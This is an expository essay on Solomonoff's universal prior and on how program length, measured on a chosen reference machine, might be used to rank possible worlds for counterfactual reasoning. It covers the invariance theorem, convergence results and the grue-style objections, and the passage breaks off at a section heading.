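# Universal priors, reference machines and counterfactual reasoning

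## Program length as a prior, and three kinds of counterfactual question

A universal prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence has come in. It gives a nonzero probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could in principle express, and higher probabilities to those with shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published the idea in 1964, and theorists still use it to model a learner that starts out knowing nothing about its subject.

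A counterfactual is a conditional about what would happen, or would have happened, in a situation that need not be the actual one, such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit." Philosophers mostly explain counterfactuals by ranking possible situations by how close they are to the actual one. Program length also ranks possibilities. It at least looks exact, whereas there is no fully agreed account of closeness, so one might hope to use program length in place of closeness. It is an open question whether this would work, and how far the answer depends on the computer used to measure the lengths.

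### Machines, languages and the length of a program

Alan Turing described his machine in 1936 as a simplified model of a person working through a procedure. It has an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one of finitely many symbols, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. A finite table of rules determines which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the symbol under the head and the machine's current internal state. According to the Church-Turing thesis, some Turing machine can carry out any fixed procedure that a human could follow. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, take this to cover essentially every model in science, since such models consist of precise rules. For quantum mechanics, the machine needs only a supply of random bits in addition.

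An ordinary Turing machine does one job, but a universal machine can do the job of any Turing machine, because part of its input describes the machine to imitate. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, state the condition exactly: for every machine T there is at least one string p such that the universal machine, given p followed by x, computes what T would compute from x alone. A programming language works similarly. Anything that some machine can do has infinitely many programs in the language, since one can always pad a program with useless lines, and different languages need programs of different lengths for the same job.

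There are infinitely many universal machines, just as there are infinitely many possible programming languages. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a machine's internal construction makes no difference when measuring length. Choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing an encoding. The reference machine, written $U$, is the universal machine chosen for measuring program lengths.

Now compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. Both are a thousand characters long, but a one-line loop prints the 9s, whereas a program for the random digits more or less has to contain them. Kolmogorov complexity turns this difference into a number:

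$$K(x) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

That is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output $x$. There is a conditional version for the case where the machine has some other string $y$ to work from:

$$K(x|y) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(y,p) = x\}$$

If $y$ has nothing to do with $x$, then $K(x|y)$ is about the same as $K(x)$. But suppose $h$ consists of one long, intricate block $y$ repeated many times. Then $K(h)$ is large because the program has to describe the block, while $K(h|y)$ is tiny because the program only has to copy $y$.

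Both quantities depend on $U$, and the dependence can be extreme. For any string, somebody could build a universal machine on which that string has complexity 1. Rathmanner and Hutter concede this but reply that such a machine would be absurdly biased towards the string. The invariance theorem limits the difference between a string's complexities on any two given universal machines to a constant that does not grow with the string. No program can compute $K$ for every string, so one often cannot find its value even though the definition fixes it.

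### From lengths to weights

A simple way to turn lengths into probabilities is to give each program of $n$ bits the weight $2^{-n}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight. But if every string of bits counts as a program, these weights can't be probabilities because their sum is infinite. The $2^n$ strings of length $n$ have a total weight of 1, and there are infinitely many lengths.

The solution is to allow only self-delimiting programs, which contain the information about where they end. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes one way to do this for the part of the input that encodes a machine. The code starts with a run of 1s followed by a 0. The universal machine counts the 1s, reads that many of the following bits as a number, and uses that number as the length of the description that comes next. No complete code of this kind is the beginning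 of another.

If we toss a fair coin forever and record the results as bits, the chance that the sequence opens with a particular $n$-bit program is $2^{-n}$. No program is the beginning of another, so the sequence can open with at most one program. Openings with different programs are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities sum to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, and it is why the weights can serve as a prior.

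Sunehag and Hutter give a simple example of the same arithmetic. If we code a carrot as 0, an apple as 10 and an orange as 11, so that the first digit separates vegetables from fruit, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If we instead code each object as a single letter of a three-letter alphabet, each gets a weight of 1/3. Both priors give equal weight to the options at each step of their code, so they differ only because the codes do.

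### Environments, and a prior over them

A passive forecaster's hypotheses only have to assign probabilities to sequences of observations. An agent also acts, so its hypotheses have to predict what follows each action it might take. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines the usual terms. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps each history to the next action. An environment is a rule that gives probabilities for the next percept after every history and action, including actions the agent never tries. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the environment as a Turing machine that receives the actions on its input tape and writes observations and rewards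 on its output tape.

There is a technical snag. Some programs produce output for a while and then run on forever without producing any more. The probabilities that such a program gives to the possible next symbols add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that nothing further arrives. A probability assignment that may leak in this way is a semimeasure. For sequences of bits the conditions are

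$$\nu(\text{empty string}) \le 1, \qquad \nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \le \nu(x),$$

and equality throughout would give an ordinary probability measure. One would like to throw the leaky programs out, but no computable list contains all the sound ones and nothing else. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards the semimeasure as mainly a formal necessity for this reason. He is unimpressed by attempts to read the leak as, say, the probability that the universe ends.

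With that in place, the universal prior has two forms. One is a weighted mixture. Take the class $\mathcal{M}$ of all environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, which includes every computable environment, and write $a_{1:t}$ and $e_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ actions and percepts. The mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}), \qquad w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

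The universal prior's probability for these percepts, given these actions, is the weighted average of the probabilities that all the environments assign to them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents weights based on Kolmogorov complexity as a natural choice. Other positive weights over the same class would also give a universal prior. As percepts come in, Bayes's rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights.

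The other form does not mention simplicity at all. Feed the reference machine random bits from a fair coin and see what comes out. For plain sequences without actions, the probability that the output begins with $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)},$$

where $U(p)=x*$ means that the output starts with $x$, and the sum runs over programs that contain no surplus bits at the end. Every long string of coin tosses is as likely as every other of the same length. Short programs still come out ahead, because more long strings begin with them. A 20-bit program is the beginning of $2^{80}$ different 100-bit strings, while a 30-bit program is the beginning of only $2^{70}$.

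Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg gives the stronger result that they yield exactly the same class of priors as the universal machine varies in one and the computable weights vary in the other. Intuitively, the first random bits describe a machine, which amounts to drawing an environment, and the remaining bits serve as its input, which amounts to drawing a history from that environment.

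In the random-bits form, an environment gets weight from every code that describes it, not only the shortest, so its weight can differ from $2^{-K}$. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* warns that these combined weights, unlike $2^{-K}$, need not stay within a constant factor when the reference machine changes.

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses the mixture $\xi$ as its model of the world. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the environments in the mixture according to their current weights. No computer can run AIXI, and it is used as a theoretical ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, treats it as the upper bound on a formal measure of machine intelligence.

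### A worked case with two programs

Suppose an agent faces a lamp with a left button and a right button. It has pressed the left button ten times, and the lamp has lit every time. On the reference machine, let a 20-bit program compute the rule "the lamp lights whenever someone presses a button", and let a 30-bit program compute "the lamp lights for the left button and stays dark for the right". (The lengths are invented to keep the arithmetic clean.)

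The prior weights are $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-30}$, so the odds in favour of the shorter program are $2^{10}$, or 1024 to 1. Both programs gave probability 1 to everything that happened, so Bayes's rule leaves the odds unchanged after ten presses. If these were the only two hypotheses, the shorter one would have 1024/1025 of the probability, or about 99.9%.

Evidence can overturn a lead like this quickly when the programs predict different outcomes. If the right button were pressed once and the lamp didn't light, the shorter program's weight would fall to zero. The lead can also shrink gradually. If a third program, also of 20 bits, has the lamp light at random half the time, each press that lights the lamp halves that program's weight relative to the 30-bit program. Ten such presses reduce its relative weight by a factor of 1024, which exactly cancels the advantage of being ten bits shorter.

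But the agent has not pressed the right button. It is nearly certain that the right button would light the lamp because one program is shorter than another, and on some other reference machine the longer program could be the shorter one.

### The closest worlds

A claim about what the right button would have done is a counterfactual, and philosophers have a general theory of claims of this form. In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) began with a recipe for deciding whether to believe a conditional, developed from a suggestion by F. P. Ramsey. You add the if-clause (the antecedent) to your beliefs, make whatever adjustments consistency requires, and check whether the main clause (the consequent) is then true. To explain when a conditional is true, rather than when to believe it, Stalnaker replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things might have been.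 "If A, then B" is true if and only if B is true in the world where A holds and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one.

A selection function takes an antecedent and a starting world and returns a single world, in which the antecedent must be true. If the antecedent is already true in the starting world, the function must return that world. The selections for different antecedents must also follow a single ordering of worlds by their resemblance to the starting world.

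David Lewis worked with the ordering directly, placing the actual world at the centre of nested spheres, with less similar worlds further out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), a counterfactual on this account is true if some world where the antecedent and consequent both hold is closer than any world where the antecedent holds without the consequent. It is also trivially true if the antecedent holds at no accessible world. In the finite case this simplifies, as Lewis sets out in *Ordering Semantics*, to the condition that the consequent holds at every closest world where the antecedent does. He notes that Stalnaker's theory shares this condition.

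Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts differ when several worlds tie for closest. Suppose a fair coin was never tossed, and the closest worlds where somebody tosses it include some with heads and some with tails. On Lewis's condition, "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false. Stalnaker's function has to return one world, so one of the two sentences is true.

The theory explains how adding a detail to the antecedent can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true while "if I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false. In the closest worlds where I strike the match, the room has air and the match lights. The closest worlds where I strike it without oxygen are further away, and there it does not light.

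None of this determines the ordering of worlds. Stalnaker acknowledged this and treated the criteria for ordering them as a pragmatic problem separate from his logic. A pair of sentences from W. V. Quine illustrates the difficulty. If Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Either answer can sound right, depending on whether the conversation is about his ruthlessness or his arsenal. Lewis measured closeness by similarity and ranked some kinds of similarity above others, and people have argued about his ranking ever since. If program length can contribute anything to the theory of counterfactuals, it would be by supplying the ordering.

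### Three kinds of question

"What would have happened if...?" covers at least three different requests, and a method that handles one of them may be useless for another.

The agent with the lamp wants to know about an action it could have taken but didn't. Decision theory needs answers of this kind. Causal decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, recommends the action that would be most likely to bring about good outcomes if one did it. Environments are well suited to answering such questions because each already contains an entry for the right button. The mixture averages those entries by weight, so the universal prior always returns an answer, though not necessarily a trustworthy one.

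Some counterfactual questions are about a particular case, with one fact changed and the rest held fixed. Suppose someone bets on tails, the dealer tosses a fair coin, it lands heads, and the bettor loses. For a bet on heads, the environment gives only a probability of one half of winning. But would the bettor have won this toss by betting on heads? Most people would say yes, because the coin landed heads and the bet had no influence on it. That answer holds the coin's actual outcome fixed, and the environment's probabilities do not determine whether one may do so. Suppose a second dealer has two fair coins and tosses one for bets on heads and the other for bets on tails. The probabilities for every bet are the same as before, but if the bettor had chosen heads, this dealer would have tossed the other coin, and the actual toss does not determine how that coin would have landed.

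Some suppositions could not be true at all, such as false statements of mathematics. If 7 were even, could two people share seven coins equally? Philosophers call conditionals of this sort counterpossibles, and the closest-worlds theory is of little use for them because no possible world makes 7 even. Stalnaker evaluates them at an "absurd world" in which every statement is true, including contradictions. On Lewis's condition, they are trivially true because there is no antecedent world to check. Either way, the conditional is true whether it ends "they could share the coins equally" or "they could not". This is a problem because people often reason from impossible suppositions and do not treat every conclusion as equally good. A mathematician, for example, may work out what would follow if a conjecture were false, without knowing whether it is. A prior over programs does not directly help,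 since all the programs in the mixture obey the same arithmetic. One of them may print the sentence "7 is even", but it then describes a world containing a false sentence, not a world in which 7 is even.

### Weight and distance

The distinction between an environment's weight in a prior and a world's distance from the actual world matters for all three kinds of question.

A world's prior weight does not measure how close it is to the actual world. An environment that outputs zeros forever has a high prior weight because its program is about as short as a program can be, but it is very remote from our world. Hardly any world is closer to ours than one that differs only by an extra scratch on one matchbox. A program for that world would presumably need whatever a program for the actual world needs, plus some bits to place the scratch, so its weight is minute and probably smaller than the actual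 world's.

Prior weight and distance also differ in structure. Once the reference machine is fixed, each environment has a prior weight on its own, whereas distance is always between two worlds, and measuring from a different world can reorder all the others. Weights add up to at most 1, so one can average with them, but closeness in the Stalnaker and Lewis theories is only an ordering. Evidence changes the weights but not how far apart two worlds are, though it may change one's opinion about which world to measure from.

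The word "weighting" makes the confusion easy. In *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, Kment describes the received view, on which we determine how close two worlds are by "weighting" different respects of similarity between them. These weights apply to respects of similarity, such as agreement in particular facts, and don't assign probabilities to worlds.

Conditional complexity, $K(x|y)$, takes two arguments, so it is the natural candidate for measuring closeness by program length. But this use would need a separate justification. The case for $2^{-K(\nu)}$ as a prior is that it includes every computable environment and lets a learner converge on correct predictions, and neither bears on which worlds are close to ours.

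## The view that the choice of machine stops mattering

Solomonoff, Hutter and most of those who build on their work accept that program lengths depend on the reference machine, but they don't think this does much harm. Changing the machine shifts a length by at most a fixed amount, while a learner's evidence can grow without limit, so they think the evidence eventually outweighs any bias in the prior that comes from the choice of machine. They can prove most of this for predictions. Rankings are harder, because the answer to a question like "which of these two worlds is simpler?" may depend on a difference in length that is smaller than the fixed amount.

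### The compiler argument

Take two universal machines, $U$ and $V$, and any string $x$. Let $p$ be the shortest program that makes $V$ output $x$. Its length is $K_V(x)$ bits. Because $U$ is universal, it can run any of $V$'s programs after reading some fixed string $q$, which is an interpreter for $V$'s language written in $U$'s language.

So $q$ followed by $p$ is a program that makes $U$ output $x$. There may be a shorter one, but there is at least this one, and therefore

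$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c_U,$$

where $c_U$ is the length of $q$. The same argument with the machines swapped gives $K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + c_V$, where $c_V$ is the length of the compiler that $V$ needs for $U$'s programs. The two complexities of $x$ therefore differ by at most the larger of the two compiler lengths. This is the invariance theorem. Nobody needs to know $x$ in order to write $q$, so the same two constants work for every string there is.

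The theorem applies even to a machine designed to make one complex string look simple. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a compiler from such a machine's language to ordinary assembly code must contain the whole string, so the compiler's length reflects the bias.

The theorem is therefore only reassuring if compilers are short. Rathmanner and Hutter adopt a "short compiler assumption" that, for any two natural systems, a single short program on one can interpret every program of the other. They admit that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". Sterkenburg points out a version of the result that doesn't need this assumption. If one fixes both machines and divides each complexity by the length of the string, the two averages converge as the string grows, however long the compilers are.

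### Dominance, and a cap on losses

The next step goes from lengths to probabilities. For plain sequences without actions, the universal mixture is $\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$. Every term in that sum is at least zero, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

$$\xi(x) \ge w(\nu)\,\nu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x \text{ and every member } \nu.$$

This is dominance. It looks too trivial to be of any use, but nearly everything in the defenders' case follows from it.

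Dominance also holds between universal priors. Write $M_U$ for the prior that comes from feeding random bits to $U$, and $M_V$ for the same with $V$. With probability $2^{-c_U}$, the random bits that $U$ reads happen to begin with the compiler $q$. From that point on, $U$ behaves exactly like $V$ reading random bits. So

$$M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c_U} M_V(x),$$

which is the form in which Sunehag and Hutter state the property.

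To see what this implies for predictions, we need a way to score them. Logarithmic loss charges a predictor $-\log_2$ of the probability that it gave to whatever happened next. A predictor that was certain and right pays nothing, one that gave the outcome probability 1/2 pays one bit, and one that gave it 1/1024 pays ten bits. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so the losses add up to $-\log_2$ of that probability. The extra loss of the mixture compared with a member $\nu$ is then

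$$-\log_2 \xi(x) + \log_2 \nu(x) = \log_2 \frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)} \le -\log_2 w(\nu).$$

The last step is dominance. With weights of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, the mixture's cumulative log loss never exceeds that of $\nu$ by more than $K(\nu)$ bits, however long the sequence is. Sterkenburg stresses that this bound holds on every sequence, with no assumption about where the sequence came from.

By the same calculation, the total loss of $M_U$ exceeds that of $M_V$ by at most $c_U$ bits. Suppose $U$ needs a 200-bit compiler to run $V$'s programs. Over a million predictions, the extra loss from using $M_U$ is then at most 200 bits, or an average of 0.0002 bits per prediction. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the per-step ratio between the probabilities that $M_U$ and $M_V$ give the actual outcomes is at least 0.99986.

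A small average loss can hide a run of bad predictions. The bound allows $M_U$ to lose all 200 bits within 200 consecutive predictions, by giving each outcome half the probability that $M_V$ gave it, and those could be the predictions that somebody cared about. Over only a thousand predictions, the average loss could be as high as 0.2 bits per prediction, which is not negligible. But the choice of machine can never add more than 200 bits to the total loss, however much data there is.

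### Convergence to the truth

Predicting almost as well as another universal prior would be of little use if both predicted badly. The same bound also limits how much worse the mixture predicts than the true environment, provided that environment is in the class.

The simplest case is an environment that produces one fixed sequence. Say its complexity is 100 bits. The true environment predicts every symbol with certainty and so has no loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times in the whole infinite sequence. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, states the result in a slightly different form, in which the amounts by which the mixture's probability for the correct symbol falls short of 1 add up, over all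 time, to at most $\ln(1/w)$, or about 69 here. Because this total is finite, the shortfalls must shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the correct ones.

Solomonoff proved the version for random sources in 1978. His theorem covers binary sequences, and Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, states it for any finite alphabet. If $\mu$ is the true source, then

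$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{a}\big(\xi(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)} = K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before step $t$, the inner sum runs over the possible next symbols, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over sequences drawn from the source. The proof needs one new inequality. At each step, the squared error is no larger than the extra logarithmic loss expected under the source, measured in natural logarithms. Dominance bounds the sum of these extra losses.

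It follows that the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. The theorem also bounds the expected number of large errors. For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the right-hand side is about 69.3. Each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 contributes more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such predictions over all time is less than 7,000. This bound assumes only that a 100-bit program describes the source. The observations need not be independent, and the source may change over time.

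Most people who act on a forecast care about mistakes and their costs, and logarithmic loss is a rather indirect measure of those. Hutter's bounds cover any cost between 0 and 1 per prediction, including the plain count of errors. Write $L_\mu$ for the expected total cost to an ideal predictor that knows the true source, and $L_\xi$ for the expected total cost to one that uses the mixture. Then

$$\sqrt{L_\xi} \le \sqrt{L_\mu} + \sqrt{2\ln(1/w(\mu))}.$$

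Even the ideal predictor makes errors if the source is random. Suppose it makes a million on average. If the source has a complexity of 100 bits, the mixture makes at most about 2.4% more errors. Switching to a machine that needs a 200-bit compiler might raise the source's complexity to 300 bits, which would raise this bound to about 4.1%. By the time the ideal predictor has made a hundred million errors, the two bounds are about 0.24% and 0.41%. The choice of machine still affects the bound, but the difference shrinks as a proportion of total errors.

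Hutter shows that bounds of this kind can't be improved in general, because they are tight for some classes and weights. He also proves that the mixture is Pareto-optimal, meaning that any predictor that does better in one environment of the class must do worse in another. But Pareto-optimality holds for mixtures with many different weights, so it can't single out a machine, and Hutter needs a separate argument, based on Occam's razor, to favour $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

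The universal prior can predict well even when the true source is not computable. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is a number that no program can calculate. No environment in the class describes this coin exactly, but Laplace's rule, which is simple and computable, estimates the chance of heads from the tosses so far and does well on any such coin. The universal prior dominates every computable predictor, including Laplace's rule, so its loss exceeds the rule's by at most a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude more generally that if some computable predictor does well on a source, the universal prior does too, whether or not the source is computable. I expect this to be the most persuasive part of the case for someone who doubts that the world is a computer program.

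### Why two universal priors come to agree

Suppose two people watch the same computable source, one using $M_U$ and the other $M_V$. Both priors give the source positive weight, so with probability 1 both people's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Their disagreement over the next symbol therefore shrinks to zero, whichever machines they started with.

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 extends this from the next symbol to the entire future. It compares two probability measures by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, including events about the infinite future. If the second measure gives positive probability to every event to which the first does, then the first measure gives probability one to this difference shrinking to zero as the data come in. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies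 the theorem to universal priors, rescaled to be proper probability measures. Each universal prior dominates the other, so the condition holds in both directions. Both people can therefore be certain in advance that their probabilities will converge as they see shared evidence.

The theorems hold with probability 1, which allows exceptions. A fair coin could land heads forever, and a universal prior would then come to expect heads instead of settling at 1/2. There are even sequences on which two given universal priors never agree, though any computable source produces such a sequence with probability 0. The theorems also cover only predictions that the next observation tests, so they don't cover what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. And they hold for the ideal priors, which no program can compute, so computable approximations have to be examined separately.

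### Short data and prior knowledge

None of this helps much with the first few observations. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, one can choose a machine whose prior predicts that continuation. They reply that real predictors rarely start from a short sequence. A person who sees three coin tosses has already seen much else, and one can write this prior knowledge as a string $y$ and place it before the new data $x$. The task is then to continue the long sequence $yx$. In the extreme case, $y$ could contain all scientific knowledge.

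They also describe an alternative method, supplying $y$ to the reference machine as extra input and weighting each environment by $2^{-K(\nu|y)}$. This suits knowledge in the form of a partial theory, whereas placing $y$ before the data suits past observations. Rathmanner and Hutter regard the two methods as nearly equivalent in theory. Hutter similarly says that a person can arrive at a subjective prior by starting from an objective one, making all of their past experience explicit, and updating on it.

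The reply has a theorem behind it. After $n$ observations, the expected total of all future errors (measured by a squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities) is at most

$$\big(K(\mu \mid x_{1:n}) + K(n)\big)\ln 2$$

plus a constant. What counts is how much of the source remains to be described once the past is available. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a source that shows the same picture over and over, where the picture has a complexity of about a million bits. At the outset, the bound on errors is in the hundreds of thousands. Once the picture has appeared in full, the bound collapses to a small number.

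But the picture is relevant to what comes next, and not all knowledge is. A million bits of chemistry may leave two priors as far apart as ever about the ending of a lost poem. The dominance inequalities show how little the mere length of $y$ guarantees. From $M_U(yx) \ge 2^{-c_U}M_V(yx)$ and $M_V(y) \ge 2^{-c_V}M_U(y)$, it follows that

$$M_U(x \mid y) \ge 2^{-(c_U + c_V)}\, M_V(x \mid y).$$

The guarantee for the new data now involves both compilers, so it is weaker than the guarantee with no prior knowledge. $M_U$ may have predicted $y$ better than $M_V$ did, by up to $c_V$ bits, and its total loss on $y$ and $x$ together may still exceed that of $M_V$ by up to $c_U$ bits. Its extra loss on $x$ can therefore reach $c_U + c_V$ bits, which is 400 bits if each compiler is 200 bits long.

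This is a worst case, and the convergence theorems imply that the disagreement eventually fades for a computable source. Rathmanner and Hutter claim only that prior knowledge "largely" mitigates the problem. That seems right when the knowledge bears on the question, but otherwise the sequence still contains little relevant data, however long it is.

### When a ranking survives a change of machine

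So far the question has been whether two people end up making the same predictions. Ordering hypotheses or worlds by program length requires a different guarantee, that if $a$ is simpler than $b$ on one machine, it is also simpler on the other.

Suppose that on $U$ the string $a$ is simpler than $b$ by $d$ bits, so that $K_U(b) - K_U(a) = d$. Moving to $V$ can make $a$ look more complex, by at most the length of the compiler that $V$ needs for $U$'s programs:

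$$K_V(a) \le K_U(a) + c_V.$$

The move can also make $b$ look simpler. The invariance theorem in the other direction limits how much:

$$K_V(b) \ge K_U(b) - c_U.$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

$$K_V(b) - K_V(a) \ge d - (c_U + c_V).$$

The right-hand side is positive only if $d$ exceeds the sum of the two compiler lengths. If all we know about the machines is the compiler lengths, we can be certain that the order stays the same only under that condition. It isn't enough for $d$ to exceed the length of the longer compiler, because the two strings can shift in opposite directions.

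For example, let $K_U(a) = 300$ and $K_U(b) = 340$, with compilers of 25 bits each way. On $V$, the complexity of $a$ may lie anywhere from 275 to 325 bits, and that of $b$ anywhere from 315 to 365. So $V$ could put $a$ at 325 and $b$ at 315. Then $a$ would go from 40 bits simpler than $b$ to 10 bits more complex, even though neither complexity changed by more than 25 bits. If $a$ and $b$ describe environments, the prior odds go from about a trillion to one in favour of $a$ to about a thousand to one against it. The theorem allows this but doesn't imply that it happens for any particular pair of machines. If $K_U(b)$ had been 351, the gap would have been 51 bits and the order could not have reversed.

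In the lamp example, the two programs differed in length by ten bits. Their order is certain to stay the same on another machine only if the two compilers together take up fewer than ten bits, which is very short for two compilers.

More data can correct the predictions after a reversal like this, as long as $a$ and $b$ predict different observations. The evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor for both people, and enough of it will overwhelm the difference between their priors. But no observation changes $K_U(a)$ or $K_V(a)$, so $a$ can remain simpler on one machine and $b$ simpler on the other, however much data arrives. Longer strings don't help either. The compiler lengths become negligible compared with the complexity of a million-bit description, but a ranking depends on the difference between two complexities, and two descriptions of a million bits each may differ in complexity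 by only a few bits.

The same condition applies to conditional complexity. The compiler $q$ lets $U$ run $V$'s program for producing $x$ from $y$, with $y$ passed along as input, so

$$K_U(x \mid y) \le K_V(x \mid y) + c_U,$$

and likewise in the other direction. Let $y$ describe the actual world, and let $a$ and $b$ describe two alternatives to it. If $a$ is closer to $y$ than $b$ is on one machine, measured by conditional complexity, the order is again certain to survive only when the gap exceeds $c_U + c_V$. This is a demanding condition for worlds that are very close to ours. With compilers of 25 bits each way, take two worlds that programs of under 50 bits can produce from a description of the actual one. The gap between them is necessarily under 50 bits as well, so the invariance theorem can never guarantee which of them is closer.

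## The view that a universal prior is only as neutral as its language

Critics of the universal prior accept the invariance theorem and the convergence results but object to the word "universal". Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage developed a view of probability on which a prior expresses the assumptions a person brings to the evidence, and rationality alone doesn't determine those assumptions. Sterkenburg points out that no prior could count as universal on this view. The critics say that in Solomonoff's theory the assumptions are contained in the reference machine, so anyone who picks a machine has picked a prior.

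### Green, grue and ten zeros

Nelson Goodman posed the underlying problem in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if someone has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they imply different colors for the next emerald.

Goodman argued that whether green is a simpler property than grue depends on the words one starts with. To an English speaker, green seems simpler because the definition of grue has to mention observation. Let "bleen" apply to things that are observed and blue, or unobserved and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "observed and grue, or unobserved and bleen", so green would look like the artificial property to them.

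Neth applies this to Solomonoff's theory. Suppose a sequence begins with ten zeros. In Python, a two-line loop prints zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then ones is longer because it needs a counter. A prior based on a Python-like machine therefore makes another zero more probable than a one. But on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter. The length of each program depends on the language's primitive operations.

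Such a machine is easy to build from an ordinary universal machine $U$. Let $V$ run every program as $U$ would, but flip each output bit after the tenth. $V$ is also universal, because flipping the bits again undoes the change. The program that prints all zeros on $U$ prints ten zeros and then ones on $V$, and the program that prints ten zeros and then ones on $U$ prints all zeros on $V$, so the two sequences swap program lengths. The predictions also swap. If $M_U$ gives a probability of 97% to an eleventh zero, $M_V$ gives 97% to a one. Adding the same rule to $V$ gives $U$, so we can't reject $V$ for being $U$ with a strange rule added.

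More data would soon correct someone who uses $V$, but we can place the switch as late as we like. If $V$ starts flipping only after the billionth bit, $M_U$ and $M_V$ give the same probability to every string of up to a billion bits, so the first billion observations cannot favour either. Specifying this late switch takes only about 30 bits to write one billion in binary, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.

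The same construction works for actions. In the lamp example, take a machine that runs programs as $U$ does but swaps "lit" and "dark" whenever someone presses the right button. On this machine, the 20-bit program describes the lamp that lights only for the left button, and the 30-bit program describes the lamp that lights for both. The prior odds of 1024 to 1 become 1 to 1024, and ten presses of the left button don't change them.

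### Whether the machine or the data comes first

The invariance theorem limits disagreement only between machines chosen in advance. For any two machines, a constant limits how much the complexity of any string can differ between them. But if the string is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterwards, no such limit holds, and the difference, as Sterkenburg puts it, "can be literally anything". The same goes for the ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors give the string.

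A construction by Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), shows how large the difference can get. Toss a fair coin a million times and call the resulting string $s$. On an ordinary machine, which he calls $U_{\text{nice}}$, there is almost certainly no short program for $s$, so its probability is around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Now define a machine $U_{\text{bad}}$ with two rules:

$$U_{\text{bad}}(0) = s, \qquad U_{\text{bad}}(1y) = U_{\text{nice}}(y).$$

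If the program is the single bit 0, the machine prints $s$. If the program starts with a 1, the machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as $U_{\text{nice}}$ would. So $U_{\text{bad}}$ can do everything that $U_{\text{nice}}$ can, using programs one bit longer, yet it gives $s$ a probability of more than one half.

The choice of machine can also make a simple string complex. Suppose a machine runs programs as $U_{\text{nice}}$ does, but prints $s$ wherever $U_{\text{nice}}$ would print a string of a million zeros, and prints the zeros wherever $U_{\text{nice}}$ would print $s$. On this machine, the string of zeros has a complexity of about a million bits.

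How serious this is depends on what the prior is for. A designer building a learner can fix the machine before any data arrive, and the invariance theorem then applies as its defenders intend. But a scientist who wants to know which of two theories the existing evidence supports picks a machine after the evidence is in. For any finite body of evidence, each theory is favoured by some universal machine, and the theorem gives no reason to reject that machine.

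Sterkenburg notes that even with both machines fixed in advance, there are always some infinite sequences on which their predictions never come to agree. The cap on the difference in their total losses doesn't prevent this, because differences at separate steps can cancel. Suppose that at every odd step $M_U$ gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.6 while $M_V$ gives it 0.5, and that at every even step these probabilities are swapped. The two disagree at every step, but the difference in their total losses never exceeds about 0.26 bits.

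Computable sources produce such sequences with probability zero, so the order of choice is the bigger problem. It arises even with ordinary finite data.

### Choosing a machine is choosing weights

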